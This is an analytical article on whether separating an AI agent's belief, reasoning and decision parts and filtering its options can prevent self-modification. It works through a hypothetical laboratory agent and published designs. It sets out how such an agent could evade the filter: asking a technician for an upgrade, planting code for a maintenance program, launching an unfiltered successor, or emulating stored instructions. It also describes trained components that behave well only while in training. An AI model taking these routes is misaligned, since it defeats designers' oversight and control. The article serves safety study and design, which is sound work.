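# Separating decision from reasoning and belief in an AI, and whether limiting its options prevents self-modification

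## The proposal and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. If those actions can affect the computer it runs on, the agent may be able to change its own code, the numerical weights a trained system computes with, or the goal itself. Researchers call this self-modification, and one proposal for preventing it starts by dividing the agent into separate programs. A belief component stores and updates the agent's estimates of how the world is. A reasoning component draws inferences, makes plans and proposes options. A decision component compares the options it receives and picks one. An option filter, which is a rule or program between the reasoning and decision components, lets through only options on an approved list. The options that get through form the option set, so if changing the agent's code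 is never in that set, the decision component can never pick it.

A participant in a September 2013 forum exchange, *Why should an AI have to self-modify in order to be super-intelligent?*, proposed a design much like this one, and designers have built agents with a similar division for reasons that have little to do with self-modification. The 2013 version also forbids the agent to change its beliefs "in unapproved ways", though it may still update an estimate on new evidence. This restriction matters because an agent with free write access to its own beliefs could make itself certain that all its work was done, or fill its memory with nonsense, without changing its code.

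Designers might want an agent like this for several reasons. An agent that rewrites itself badly may be unable to repair itself, since it would have to use the damaged code to judge the damage. It could also remove its own safeguards. If a spending limit is part of the agent's code, an agent that can change its code can change the limit. Self-modifying programs are also hard to reason about. If an engineer tests an agent on Monday and it may be running a different program by Thursday, the tests have to cover every program it could turn into.

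Self-modification could also change an agent's goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe the worry that a highly intelligent agent would swap its goal for something trivially achievable and then strive only to survive. How likely this is is debatable. Omohundro (2008), in an influential paper on the tendencies to expect in advanced AI, argued that such systems will tend to improve themselves unless designers explicitly counteract it, but that almost all of them will protect their goals from modification. On that view, clumsy or unsupervised self-improvement is a greater danger than deliberate changes of goal, though Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

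An agent that cannot modify its own code can report its bugs but cannot fix them, and it can get better at its work only by improving the information it works with. Filtering the agent's options also limits only what it can choose, without changing what it would prefer to choose. Everitt and colleagues expect that it will be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, and they conclude that an agent that does not want to do so is the more robust solution.

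### A laboratory agent, with and without the filter

Suppose an agent runs a research laboratory's computers. It can schedule a job, write a file to a folder that staff and other programs share, email the staff, or replace its own decision code. Its goal is for jobs to finish on time.

To choose between options, the agent needs a utility function, the numerical scale by which it ranks outcomes. In the form that Everitt and colleagues use, each step of the agent's life gets a number between 0 and 1, and the total is

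u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the agent prefers utility soon to utility later. For the laboratory, let each day's number be the share of that day's jobs that finish on time, and let γ be 0.9. A steady share of 0.8 is then worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 8.0.

In a decision cycle without the filter, the belief component receives the night's logs and passes its current estimates to the reasoning component. It estimates that the queue is full every afternoon, the machines stand idle after midnight, and 70% of jobs finish on time. The reasoning component uses these estimates to work out four options, and passes them to the decision component with a forecast for each. The decision component scores each forecast with its utility function and picks the option with the highest score.

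| Option | Forecast share of jobs on time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule the long jobs for the night | 0.80 every day | 8.00 |
| Email staff, asking for shorter jobs | 0.75 every day | 7.50 |
| Write a better user guide to the shared folder | 0.72 every day | 7.20 |
| Replace the decision code with a faster version | 0.50 on the first day, then 0.95 | 9.05 |

The agent replaces its decision code because it predicts that a day of disruption followed by a long run of better days will score higher than any other option, not because it has a special drive to modify itself. If the forecast is wrong, or if the new code drops a safeguard that the utility function didn't include, the laboratory finds out only after the change.

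With the filter in place, the logs still come in, the belief component passes on the same estimates, and the reasoning component produces the same four options with the same forecasts. The filter then checks each option against its approved list of scheduling, writing files and sending email, and discards the replacement. The decision component receives the other three options and picks the night schedule, at 8.00. The jobs run, their logs go to the belief component, and the next cycle begins.

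The reasoning component can still draft new decision code. The 2013 proposal explicitly allowed an agent to write code and store it as text among its beliefs, but forbade the agent to replace its own parts with that code.

Filtering out one of the four options lowers the best score available to the agent by 1.05 points on its own scale, and removing an option can never raise that score. The filter doesn't change the utility function, which would still give a high score to any other course of action with a similar forecast.

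### Three grades of self-modification

People who argue about whether an agent "can modify itself" often have different events in mind, and the design handles them very differently.

The simplest kind of self-modification is a rewrite, which is a change to the agent's code, weights or goals. Direct self-modification means choosing an option that makes this change, like the last row of the table. Indirect self-modification means causing the change through an action on the world, such as getting a person or another program to make it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code. They also mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which shows that a change can be accidental and need not be an improvement.

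An agent can also come to emulate a different program, behaving as that program would while its own code stays the same. The standard illustration from computer science is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a description of any other machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do, without changing its own fixed table of rules. In the laboratory, the reasoning component might store a long set of instructions among the agent's beliefs and consult it every morning when it makes its forecasts. An engineer who compared the agent's code with the original would find no difference. But the decision component ranks options by their forecasts, so if the stored instructions produce the forecasts, they largely determine the choice.

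Finally, an agent may produce a successor, a separate system that it builds or starts to act in its place or pursue its goals. The laboratory agent could schedule a job that is itself an agent, with different decision code and no filter, and let it take over the queue while the original remained idle and unmodified.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has seen and done so far to its next action. Everitt and colleagues represent that record as a history, a string of actions and percepts (a percept is whatever the environment sends back), so a policy π takes a history h and returns an action π(h). The laboratory agent's beliefs, reasoning, filter and decision code jointly determine its policy, and a change to any of them can change it. A restriction that protected only the decision code would therefore leave most of the agent's behaviour unprotected.

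An agent's code can change without changing its policy, for example when a rewrite only makes the code run faster. Everitt and colleagues count such a rewrite among the modifications that could be beneficial. Under emulation, the code is fixed and, strictly speaking, so is the policy, since the rule was always "read the stored instructions and follow them". With a successor, the first agent's code and policy may both be intact while something else acts. No single test of the code or the policy catches all the cases that would worry a laboratory director.

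### Why learning is hard to place

Any agent that learns changes how it acts. If that counts as self-modification, the restriction also forbids learning, which is undesirable.

By definition, a policy takes the whole history as its input, so an agent can learn without changing its policy. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, an agent estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every result. A laboratory agent using Q-learning might send long jobs to machine A in its first week and, after three crashes, send them to machine B. The rule "after three crashes on A, use B" already followed from the algorithm on the first day. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count Q-learning as a change of policy, because the agent follows one policy throughout, even though the action it takes in a given situation can change over time.

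This definition is tidy, but it may exclude too much from self-modification. An agent whose fixed code loads and runs whatever program it finds in the shared folder also follows one policy throughout, so if the learner doesn't count as self-modifying, neither does this emulator. A definition based on weights has the opposite problem. Training a neural network consists of changing its weights, so a literal reading of "changing one's own weights" would count every training step as self-modification.

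One could distinguish learning from self-modification by who makes the change. In ordinary learning, an update rule built in by the designers runs after each result, whatever the decision component picked, so the agent never has to choose to update its weights. This separates learning from direct self-modification, but it works less well for the other routes, because an agent's choices determine what it learns from. If the laboratory agent can foresee how certain jobs will shift its later estimates, it can schedule those jobs to cause that shift. It may also learn methods as well as facts. A stored estimate that machine A is unreliable is plainly a belief, but a stored procedure for planning a week's work is closer to a program, and a rich enough collection of such procedures is a programming language.

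*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. It treats learning over time, making a large improvement to oneself and building a powerful tool as settings for one family of problems, called robust delegation, about how an agent can make sure that a more capable successor serves the original goals. It does not try to draw the line, which seems right for theory. But a filter has to accept or reject particular options, and a rough division is enough for that. Updates by a built-in rule count as learning, and stored material counts as emulation once it directs the agent's choices in the way that its code would, though some cases will fall in between.

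### Two claims

The case for the filter contains two claims that are easy to run together.

The narrow claim is that the agent will not choose direct self-modification. This follows almost by logic, since the decision component can't pick an option that isn't in the option set. The claim does require that the filter catch every direct self-modification and stay in place, and that every action pass through the decision component. These conditions are demanding for real software, but they concern the agent's own construction, which engineers know how to inspect.

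The broad claim is that the agent will not end up modified or replaced. The agent's construction is no longer enough to establish this, because the claim covers everything that could follow from the remaining options. In the laboratory, each of the three kinds of option provides a way round. The agent could write new decision code to the shared folder, where an overnight maintenance program installs whatever it finds. It could email a technician to ask for an upgrade, or schedule the job that starts a successor. The approved list permits all of these because it restricts only the kind of option, not the contents of the file, email or job.

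Demski and Garrabrant explain why this problem goes beyond one badly drawn list. They contrast a person playing a video game, who acts on the game only through a controller and never has to think about himself as part of it, with an agent that lives inside the world it is trying to change. The second has no well-defined channels for input and output, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. The laboratory agent is in the second position, because its decision code and its filter are both files on machines it looks after. The approved list separates options that concern the agent from options that concern the world, even though the agent is part of the world.

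In the laboratory example, an agent that merely follows its utility function could have a strong incentive to take such a detour. Suppose the reasoning component proposes the email to the technician, an answer takes a day, and jobs run at the present 70% in the meantime. If the technician agrees, the agent gets its new code a day late, which is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 9.05, or about 8.85. If the technician refuses, the agent falls back on the night schedule a day late, which is worth 7.90. Scheduling at once is worth 8.00. The email is therefore the better choice if the chance of agreement is above roughly 11%, and the filter allows it even when working perfectly.

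The numbers are made up and the agent is crude. A real agent might never think of the email, or its utility function might penalize sending it. Its surroundings might also contain no technician, maintenance program or spare machine. The 2013 proposal relied on something like this last condition. Its proposer granted that an agent released into the world could upload new code to another computer, which would amount to self-modification, and assumed that people would make the agent safe before releasing it.

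## Architectures that separate belief, reasoning and decision

The 2013 proposal was an idea in a forum thread, but engineers had been running agents with a similar division since the 1980s. They divided their agents to make them quick to react and easy to maintain. These designs and several recent ones are relevant to self-modification because each has a part that proposes options, a part that picks one, and a part that the agent is not supposed to be able to alter. The designs draw the boundaries between these parts in quite different places.

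### The belief-desire-intention loop

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an agent that stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its beliefs are estimates of the current state of the world, its desires are objectives that may conflict with one another, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The agent needs intentions because the world changes while it is computing. If it chose again after every change, it might never act, and if it always finished what it had started, it would carry on with plans that no longer made sense. Storing its last choice lets it keep to that choice until something significant happens.

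Each turn of the loop begins with a queue of events, such as new radar readings. An option generator reads the queue and returns a list of options. A deliberator selects some of them and adds them to the agent's intentions. If an intention calls for a basic action at that moment, the agent carries it out. The agent then adds any new outside events to the queue and drops the desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

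In this form the loop is too slow to use, because working out what follows from a set of beliefs can take unlimited time. Working systems take their options from a library of plans that engineers wrote in advance. Each plan lists its steps, the event that triggers it and the conditions under which the agent can carry it out. Wooldridge concludes in the lecture slides *Practical Reasoning Agents* that "an agent with no plans has no options".

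Limiting the plans an agent can draw on is a stronger restriction than filtering its options. Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, in which a separate agent handled each arriving aircraft. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but the engineers wrote plans only for the trajectories that used the least fuel. The option generator has no plan for the low, fast approach, so it never produces that option and nothing has to filter it out. Likewise, without a plan for rewriting the agent's code, it could not produce that option.

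In the tasks Rao and Georgeff have in mind, the best action depends on the environment and not on the system's internal state. For example, an aircraft's best approach path depends on the wind, not on the state of the computer that calculates it. This assumption removes most of the reason for a system to modify itself. It fails for the laboratory agent, which runs on the machines it manages, so faster decision code would get more jobs done on time.

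Wooldridge's version of the loop has a different order, which affects where a filter should go. The agent receives a percept, revises its beliefs and generates options. A function called "filter", which despite its name acts as the decision component, then chooses among the options. A planner then works out how to achieve what the agent has chosen, and the agent executes the resulting list of actions. The decision component therefore chooses an end without comparing the means of achieving it.

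Suppose the laboratory agent worked like this and chose the intention "shorten the afternoon queue". Its planner might do that by moving jobs to the night or by replacing the decision code. A filter placed just before the agent chose its intention would check "shorten the afternoon queue" and allow it. To block the replacement, the restriction has to cover either the planner's list of actions or the finished plan before the agent executes it. Wooldridge describes planning as automatic programming, and by that description this agent writes and runs small programs as part of its normal work.

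Rao and Georgeff's agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires, only over what it does with its intentions. A joke that Wooldridge retells about a household robot illustrates how an agent can still have indirect control. The robot's rules require it to keep a commitment until it has fulfilled it or until fulfilling it becomes impossible. When its owner asks for the last beer, the robot fetches the bottle and smashes it on purpose. Nobody can now bring the owner that beer, so the robot's rules, which it hasn't changed, no longer require it to keep its commitment.

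### A language model in the loop

Engineers wrote the Sydney plans by hand. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a BDI agent from the University of Utah in which a large language model writes the plans. Its running example is the question of how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon at his record pace.

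The loop has seven phases. The model first extracts a goal, some concrete facts and an abstract description of the task ("task requires computing a ratio"). It then turns the goal into an intention with a test of success, in this example that a value called "final answer" exists. Next it searches its plan library for a plan that fits. If it finds none, it writes one: look up the pace, look up the distance, divide, round, report. In the fourth phase it carries out the steps, using web search, a file reader and a command shell. Ordinary code, which the designers call the harness, checks the result of every step and then whether the agent has met the whole goal. In the last phase, the model reviews the plan library and keeps, refines or removes each plan based on how often it succeeded. By default, this review happens after every three intentions.

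The model therefore both proposes and chooses, while the order of the phases and the harness stay fixed. No separate part removes options before the agent acts. Lawton and colleagues plan to add a learned intention filter, a layer of consistency rules and points where a person must give approval, but have not built them yet. The harness sensibly checks whether a step has succeeded instead of relying on the model's own report. But this check comes after the step has run, and in about nine cases out of ten it is a simple pattern match, such as whether a value with the right name exists. In one run the model looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace, an error that checking for a value called "denominator" can't catch.

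During a step, the model chooses which searches and shell commands to run. A filter on whole plans would approve "compute the time" without checking the commands the model uses to do it. If the shell can reach the plan library file, the agent can also edit its plans outside the review phase.

The review phase is hard to reconcile with a ban on self-modification. The plan library persists between sessions, so the agent's later behavior depends on instructions it wrote earlier, even though its code and weights have not changed. Lawton and colleagues intend this emulation, because they want an agent that gains from experience without retraining. They also load the finished library into new agents so that those start with the old agent's experience. Forbidding the agent to write its own plans would restore the safety of the Sydney system, but engineers would again need to foresee every situation.

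### A world model and a fixed cost

The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results instead of looking them up in a plan library. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module assigns each predicted state a single number, the "energy", which represents the agent's discomfort. The agent also has a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the other modules to the task.

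The modules are differentiable. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, this means each one can easily estimate how an objective changes with its own input and pass that information back to the modules before it. So the actor can improve a proposal without trying variants at random. If it proposes moving 60% of the long jobs to the night, it can calculate from the predicted energy whether 61% would be better, adjust the proposal, and repeat until no small change helps. It then carries out the first action or the first few, and the cycle starts again with a new perception.

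The actor proposes actions and picks among them using scores from the cost module. No module removes options, so the agent can choose anything its effectors can do. If they can reach the computer it runs on, changing that computer is one of its options, and only a high predicted cost would deter it. The design relies on the agent's preferences, an approach Everitt and colleagues consider more robust than limiting what the agent can do.

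As a safeguard, one half of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and cannot learn. Designers might assign a high energy to being close to a fire or wielding a dangerous tool, and a low energy to having a full battery. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. According to the forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained neural network.

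LeCun hard-wires the intrinsic cost but allows the configurator to modulate it, so as to drive different behaviour at different times. Suppose the laboratory agent's intrinsic cost adds a penalty for late jobs to a penalty for risky operations, and the configurator sets the weight of each. If the configurator set the weight on risk to zero, the agent would plan without regard to risk, even though the hard-wired module was still as the engineers had built it. Designers who want the intrinsic cost to have a fixed effect therefore have to limit the configurator too.

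The intrinsic cost also takes its input from modules that learn. A penalty for being near a fire works only if perception and the world model keep representing fire as the engineers assumed. If neither represents the agent's own code, the intrinsic cost can't penalize changing it.

LeCun presents the architecture as a route to controllable, steerable AI. Another post, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that it might be one, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost module. The objection is fair, because LeCun suggests hard-wired drives for curiosity and empathy, and naming a drive is much easier than writing the formula that produces it.

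### The tool list as an option set

An agent built on a language model usually acts by calling tools, which are functions provided by other software, and its developer lists the tools it may call. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers put this list in a configuration file containing no program code, so that an auditor can read what an agent may do without reading how it works. In its example, an agent that reviews software changes gets two GitHub tools, one to fetch the proposed changes and one to post a comment. The file also lets the agent call another agent, a style checker with its own file, so the auditor must also read that file and the files of any agents the style checker can call.

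The framework enforces its limits by changing the probabilities with which the model picks its actions. If C is the set of allowed actions, the probability of an allowed action a becomes

π_safe(a) = π_raw(a) ÷ (the sum of π_raw over all actions in C)

and every other action gets probability zero. Suppose the laboratory agent were a language model that would replace its decision code with probability 0.50, schedule the night jobs with 0.30, email staff with 0.15 and write the user guide with 0.05. With the replacement disallowed, the other three add up to 0.50, and dividing by that gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their order and their ratios stay the same.

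In practice a language model produces an action piece by piece, and the framework blocks any piece that would lead to a disallowed action. This still prevents disallowed actions, but it can distort the probabilities of the allowed ones. Suppose writing decision code is disallowed, and the model begins with "schedule" half the time and "write" half the time. After "write", it continues with "decision code" in 98% of cases and "user guide" in 2%. The formula would give the user guide a probability of about 0.02. Blocking piece by piece gives it 0.50, because once the model has begun with "write", the user guide is the only ending left. An agent restricted in this way may do something it would rarely have chosen without the restriction.

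Cao and colleagues prefer this method to letting a model produce any action and checking it afterwards, since whoever designs the checker has to anticipate every possible violation. Writing the tests that define C takes the same foresight, although a short list of approved tools is easier to write than a long list of prohibitions. But each test only takes an action and returns yes or no, so a test that allows posting a comment allows it regardless of what the comment might lead a reader to do.

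The framework also separates reasoning from acting. A reasoning policy produces a chain of thought, and an action policy then uses it to pick an action. Cao and colleagues note that one language model may serve as both policies, with the surrounding software enforcing the order. They also want deployed agents to improve with use, by storing written lessons from failures, by training on their own successful attempts and by reinforcement learning. The last two change the model's weights, so the policy that picks among the agent's tools can change even if the list of tools stays fixed.

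| Design | Proposes options | Removes options | Picks | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire-intention agent with hand-written plans | Option generator, from the plan library | Nothing; engineers leave unwanted plans unwritten | Deliberator | Plan library and loop |
| Utah version | Language model | Nothing yet | Language model | Order of phases and harness |
| World model with fixed cost | Actor | Nothing; the cost discourages | Actor, using the cost module's scores | Intrinsic cost, apart from its settings |
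| Language-model agent with a tool list | Language model | Tool list and action tests | The same model, as a rule | Configuration file |

### How much the proposing part decides

A decision component that picks from a short list has less influence than its name suggests. Suppose the laboratory's reasoning component draws up 1,000 schedules for the week and passes three of them to the decision component, which picks one. The work of narrowing 1,000 schedules down to one can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities:

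- the whole selection: log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 bits
- the reasoning component's share: log₂ (1,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 8.4 bits
- the decision component's share: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

The 1,000 schedules are already a selection from the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which twenty jobs can run. Choosing one order from all of these takes 61 bits, of which the decision component still supplies 1.6. Narrowing them to 1,000 accounts for 51 bits. A reasoning component that drew its 1,000 orders at random would not be using those 51 bits to steer the outcome, but a useful planner doesn't choose its orders at random.

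Bits measure how far a part narrows the options, but they don't measure how much is at stake. The laboratory's filter discards one option in four, which is only 0.4 bits of selection, yet its designers care about that selection most. The last three schedules could also include a harmless one and a ruinous one, and then the 1.6 bits used to choose among them would matter a great deal.

On the other hand, even 1.6 bits may overstate the decision component's influence, because that component ranks options by forecasts the reasoning component supplies. If the reasoning component favoured one schedule, it could submit that schedule with two others that were bound to score worse. The reasoning component would then determine the choice, even though the decision component was working correctly.

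Designers can give the decision component a larger share of the selection. If the reasoning component passes on all 1,000 schedules, the decision component makes the whole 10-bit selection among them, but it has to score them all. A separate program can make the forecasts, so that the part that proposes a plan doesn't also predict how well it will work. LeCun's design does this with its world model. It also uses the predicted cost to guide the actor's search from the start, so the scores affect which plans are proposed as well as which one is chosen. This helps only as far as the forecasts and the costs are right.

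### Choosing what to think about

An agent with limited time has to make decisions while it reasons, but the division between reasoning and deciding assumes that a reasoning component can avoid this. A chess program has to decide which lines of play to examine further. The laboratory agent, with an hour left before the night run, might refine its best schedule, try a quite different one, or write a small program to search for schedules faster. Each option takes time and has a likely benefit.

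Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent "metalevel rational" if it chooses the best combination of computations and action, given that the computations take time. They describe one machine that does the computing and a second that controls which computations it does. Seen this way, the reasoning component contains its own decision component, whose options are computations. A filter that checks proposed actions applies only after this inner component has chosen which computations to run.

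The inner choices can also change how the agent reasons later. It may store a shortcut, or stop running a check that takes too long. The Utah agent's review phase is a choice of this kind. Cao and colleagues define reasoning steps as steps that leave the outside world unchanged. This is true in their formal model, but the steps still update the agent's memory, which affects its later actions. In the laboratory, reasoning steps change the outside world too, because the agent thinks on the same machines that run the jobs.

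The natural reply is to make the inner chooser simple and fixed. Russell and Subramanian consider full metalevel rationality rarely useful, because choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. They note that simple rules, such as a limit on how far a chess program looks ahead, have worked well. Wooldridge's loop has a similar component that decides only whether the agent should stop and reconsider its intentions. He reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did well where the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better where it changed fast. A fixed rule can therefore be good enough if the designers know the setting in which the agent will operate.

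Such rules control how long an agent thinks more easily than what it thinks about. The Auton framework gives each task a budget of tokens, the units of text a language model produces. It pushes the model to be briefer as the budget runs out, but the model decides what to write within that budget.

Keeping the parts separate may also reduce performance, because the best program for a given machine might not divide neatly into believing, reasoning and deciding. Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should look for the best program a given machine can run, because designers control programs, not individual actions or computations. They suspect, but say they have not proved, that the simple agent designs AI researchers usually start from are a poor basis for that search.

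### Reading the beliefs directly

If the problem comes from an agent making choices, one could remove its decision component and read answers directly from its beliefs. This idea also came up in the 2013 forum exchange. The most developed version is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a separate inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

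Suppose someone asks whether machine A will crash this afternoon. One theory, overheating, has a probability of 0.7 and makes a crash 90% likely. The other, a software fault, has a probability of 0.3 and makes a crash 20% likely. The probability of a crash is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. An agent that chose the highest-scoring answer might instead say 0.95, if it expected that answer to persuade a technician to buy a better machine and more jobs to finish on time as a result. The inference machine would still answer 0.69, because its calculation does not include the technician's reaction.

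A system with no set of options to choose from cannot choose to replace its own code. But people still choose its questions and act on its answers. An engineer could ask which change to the system's code would improve its forecasts, and then make that change. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that filters the options of an agent that does choose. The system would estimate the probability that an action the agent proposes would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

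A predictor whose answers people act on can affect the events it predicts. Suppose staff stop maintaining a machine if its published chance of failure exceeds 50%, and the machine fails 95% of the time without maintenance and 30% of the time with it. A published forecast of 95% would be exactly right, because staff would stop maintaining the machine, but so would a forecast of 30%, because they would keep maintaining it. The predictor therefore cannot choose between them on the evidence alone.

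Training can determine which forecast the predictor publishes, with bad results. Forecasts are commonly scored by the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. The average score is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the gloomy forecast and 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, for the hopeful one, because a machine that nearly always fails is easier to predict. A training process that compared predictors by the scores of their published forecasts would therefore favour the gloomy forecast, which gets the machine abandoned, even though nobody has given the predictor a goal concerning machines.

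One remedy is to train only on events that were over before the predictor gave its answer, so that no answer can have influenced them. Another is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" does this by hiding the answer from everyone on some randomly chosen occasions and scoring the oracle only on those. In the example, this yields 0.30, the rate for a machine that staff keep maintaining. But the answers then describe a world in which no one received them. If staff hold back jobs whenever the system forecasts a long queue, the forecast will be wrong each time they heed it, though it may still be useful as a warning.

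The loop can also occur within a single agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and that searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement it proved is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement with a false premise counts as true. When an agent rejects an option because of a forecast, it may never see a result that could correct that forecast, and more reasoning doesn't help.

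### Components with aims of their own

In the designs described so far, each part does the job its designer gave it. But most of the recent designs train their parts, and training searches a huge number of possible programs for one that scores well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the program it finds may itself run a search, with its own objective. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Training selects the program for its score, so the program's objective has to help with that score, but it is likely to be a simpler substitute for the training objective. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a training process that selects for making pizza may find a program whose objective is to knead dough.

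This problem can occur in several places in a split agent. Suppose designers want good plans and train the reasoning component by rewarding it whenever the decision component adopts one of its plans. If a plan can look better than it is, this training rewards the reasoning component for persuading the decision component, even when the plan is bad. Demski and Garrabrant describe the difficulty as asking a subsystem to do a task without asking it to convince the rest of the system that it is doing the task. They know of no general solution that avoids giving the subsystem the whole goal.

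They also recommend that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful, but split agents often do. The laboratory's decision component compares a few scores and takes the highest, while its reasoning component models the staff, the machines and possibly the decision component. If the two worked against each other, the decision component would have no way to counter the reasoning component.

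In a worse case, the trained component works out that it is in training, behaves well to survive, and changes its behaviour afterwards. Testing may not reveal this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should only print 1, and ask how long one must watch it before trusting it never to print 0. The longest possible wait before a program's first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. They find that neither averaging over all programs of a given length nor favouring fast ones solves the problem. These results concern arbitrary programs that nobody can read, so they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training produces a component with plans of its own.

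Demski and Garrabrant accept that this problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design entirely by hand, which covers the Sydney agents but hardly any system that learns. Bengio and colleagues instead aim for a training target under which a component could not pursue goals of its own. Each question has exactly one correct probability given the data and the theories' initial probabilities, so a component that reached the target would have nothing left to choose. But a trained network only approximates the target, and its errors could still follow a pattern that serves some goal.

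### Designs on paper and in training

A design document can show that a division is coherent, meaning that each part could do its job with the inputs it receives and the decision component never has to pick an option that the filter has removed. For hand-written agents, it can show more. Rao and Georgeff verified certain properties of their agents by model checking, a method that goes through a system's possible behaviours. The plans could be checked because engineers had written all of them, and the guarantee holds as long as the environment behaves as the engineers described it.

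The document describes the intended function of each part of a trained system, but training determines how the parts actually behave. In the Auton framework, the surrounding software can guarantee that no unlisted tool call runs. But the model's weights determine whether its chain of thought guides the action that follows, and no configuration file records this.

LeCun's architecture has a similar gap. Information about how to lower the energy can flow back from the cost module through the actor, perception and the world model, and LeCun intends it to be used for both planning and learning. If it adjusts only the proposed actions, the agent looks for a better plan. If it also adjusts the world model, the agent can lower its predicted discomfort by learning to expect pleasant things, so that its goal distorts its beliefs. Engineers can guard against this by training the world model only on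 how well it predicts observations. The diagram of the modules is the same either way, so they would need to test the trained world model on situations where the accurate prediction is unpleasant to find out whether its beliefs are distorted.

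## The argument that an AI could be kept from rewriting itself, and the objections

In the September 2013 forum exchange, the design's proposer wrote that "none of the options given to the decision subroutine" would involve changing the AI's code. A critic had objected that an AI is just code, so any AI that can write code can rewrite itself. The proposer answered that an AI would have to be able both to write code and to replace its own parts with it, and that the design removes only the second ability.

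Another critic asked the proposer to clarify what "itself" means. An AI that never modifies its own code still changes the world, and those changes may bring a different AI into existence. This objection doesn't affect the narrow claim, since the decision component still never chooses a rewrite, but it is a serious problem for the broad claim.

People had argued about the same subject at greater length that January on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. In the comments under *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post about the Singularity Institute, a charity that researched the dangers of advanced AI, a commenter whose account no longer exists defended the idea of an AI that does not modify itself against several others.

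### The case in five premises

The defender made the case piecemeal, in replies. A fuller forum comment on the same three-part design supplies the definition in the first premise and the contrast in the third. Put in order, the argument is:

1. An AI counts as self-modifying if it is "effectively capable of" altering any part of its own code whenever it likes. Otherwise it is non-self-modifying.
2. A non-self-modifying AI can still become better at reasoning, because it can make valid changes to a database of reasoning methods.
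3. The ability to carry out any calculation doesn't include the ability to alter other programs on the same machine. A web page can calculate freely, but it can't alter the browser that displays it.
4. Some of what an AI program outputs is outside the AI's control, so people can get answers from the program without relying on anything the AI chose to tell them.
5. Designers decide which abilities an AI gets. They need not let it start new programs, delete its memories at will or control all its input and output.

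It would follow that designers can build a capable and useful AI that never rewrites itself.

The definition in the first premise is too loose. An AI that could rewrite all of its code except one line would count as non-self-modifying, because there is one change it couldn't make. The comment that offers the definition also describes "capable of" as vague. But the design it then describes is stricter. Nothing can change the AI's thinking and decision algorithms, though its belief database can change. The objections are worth testing against this design.

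To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a researcher asks the program for the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true. In the defender's design, the program looks up the figure in the belief database and prints it. The AI never learns that anyone asked, so it has no chance to choose an answer. The defender called this output of the AI program, not output of the AI.

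### Writing a new program and running it

A commenter called Kindly objected that a sufficiently powerful AI could always modify itself by default. It could write a different program from scratch, run it and turn itself off. Kindly added that the AI would have a motive to do this if the database of approved methods kept it from using its processing power efficiently. Designers could try to think of safeguards, but Kindly considered that inherently risky if the AI became smarter than they were.

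The defender replied that, by the same argument, a sufficiently powerful web page could write a new browser, run it and turn itself off. But a page can start new processes on the computer only if someone has given it a privilege it didn't need. If it can only calculate, it can at most simulate a browser.

This is a good reply to the words "by default". Writing a program and starting it are different operations, and operating systems routinely allow one without the other. A process that lacks permission to start programs doesn't gain it by becoming better at mathematics, but it might become better at finding mistakes in the software that enforces the restriction. Another commenter warned against assuming that a clever system lacks access to something because its designers have fixed the security holes they know of. Kindly's objection therefore depends on an engineering problem, which is how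 well people can secure a computer against a program running on it. The analogy with browsers doesn't settle this, because the people who write hostile web pages are no cleverer than the people who write browsers.

The reply also fails for an AI that has to start programs as part of its work. The laboratory agent, for example, schedules jobs, which are programs. Taking away its privilege to start them would answer the objection, but the agent would then be useless to the laboratory.

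### Simulating a new program

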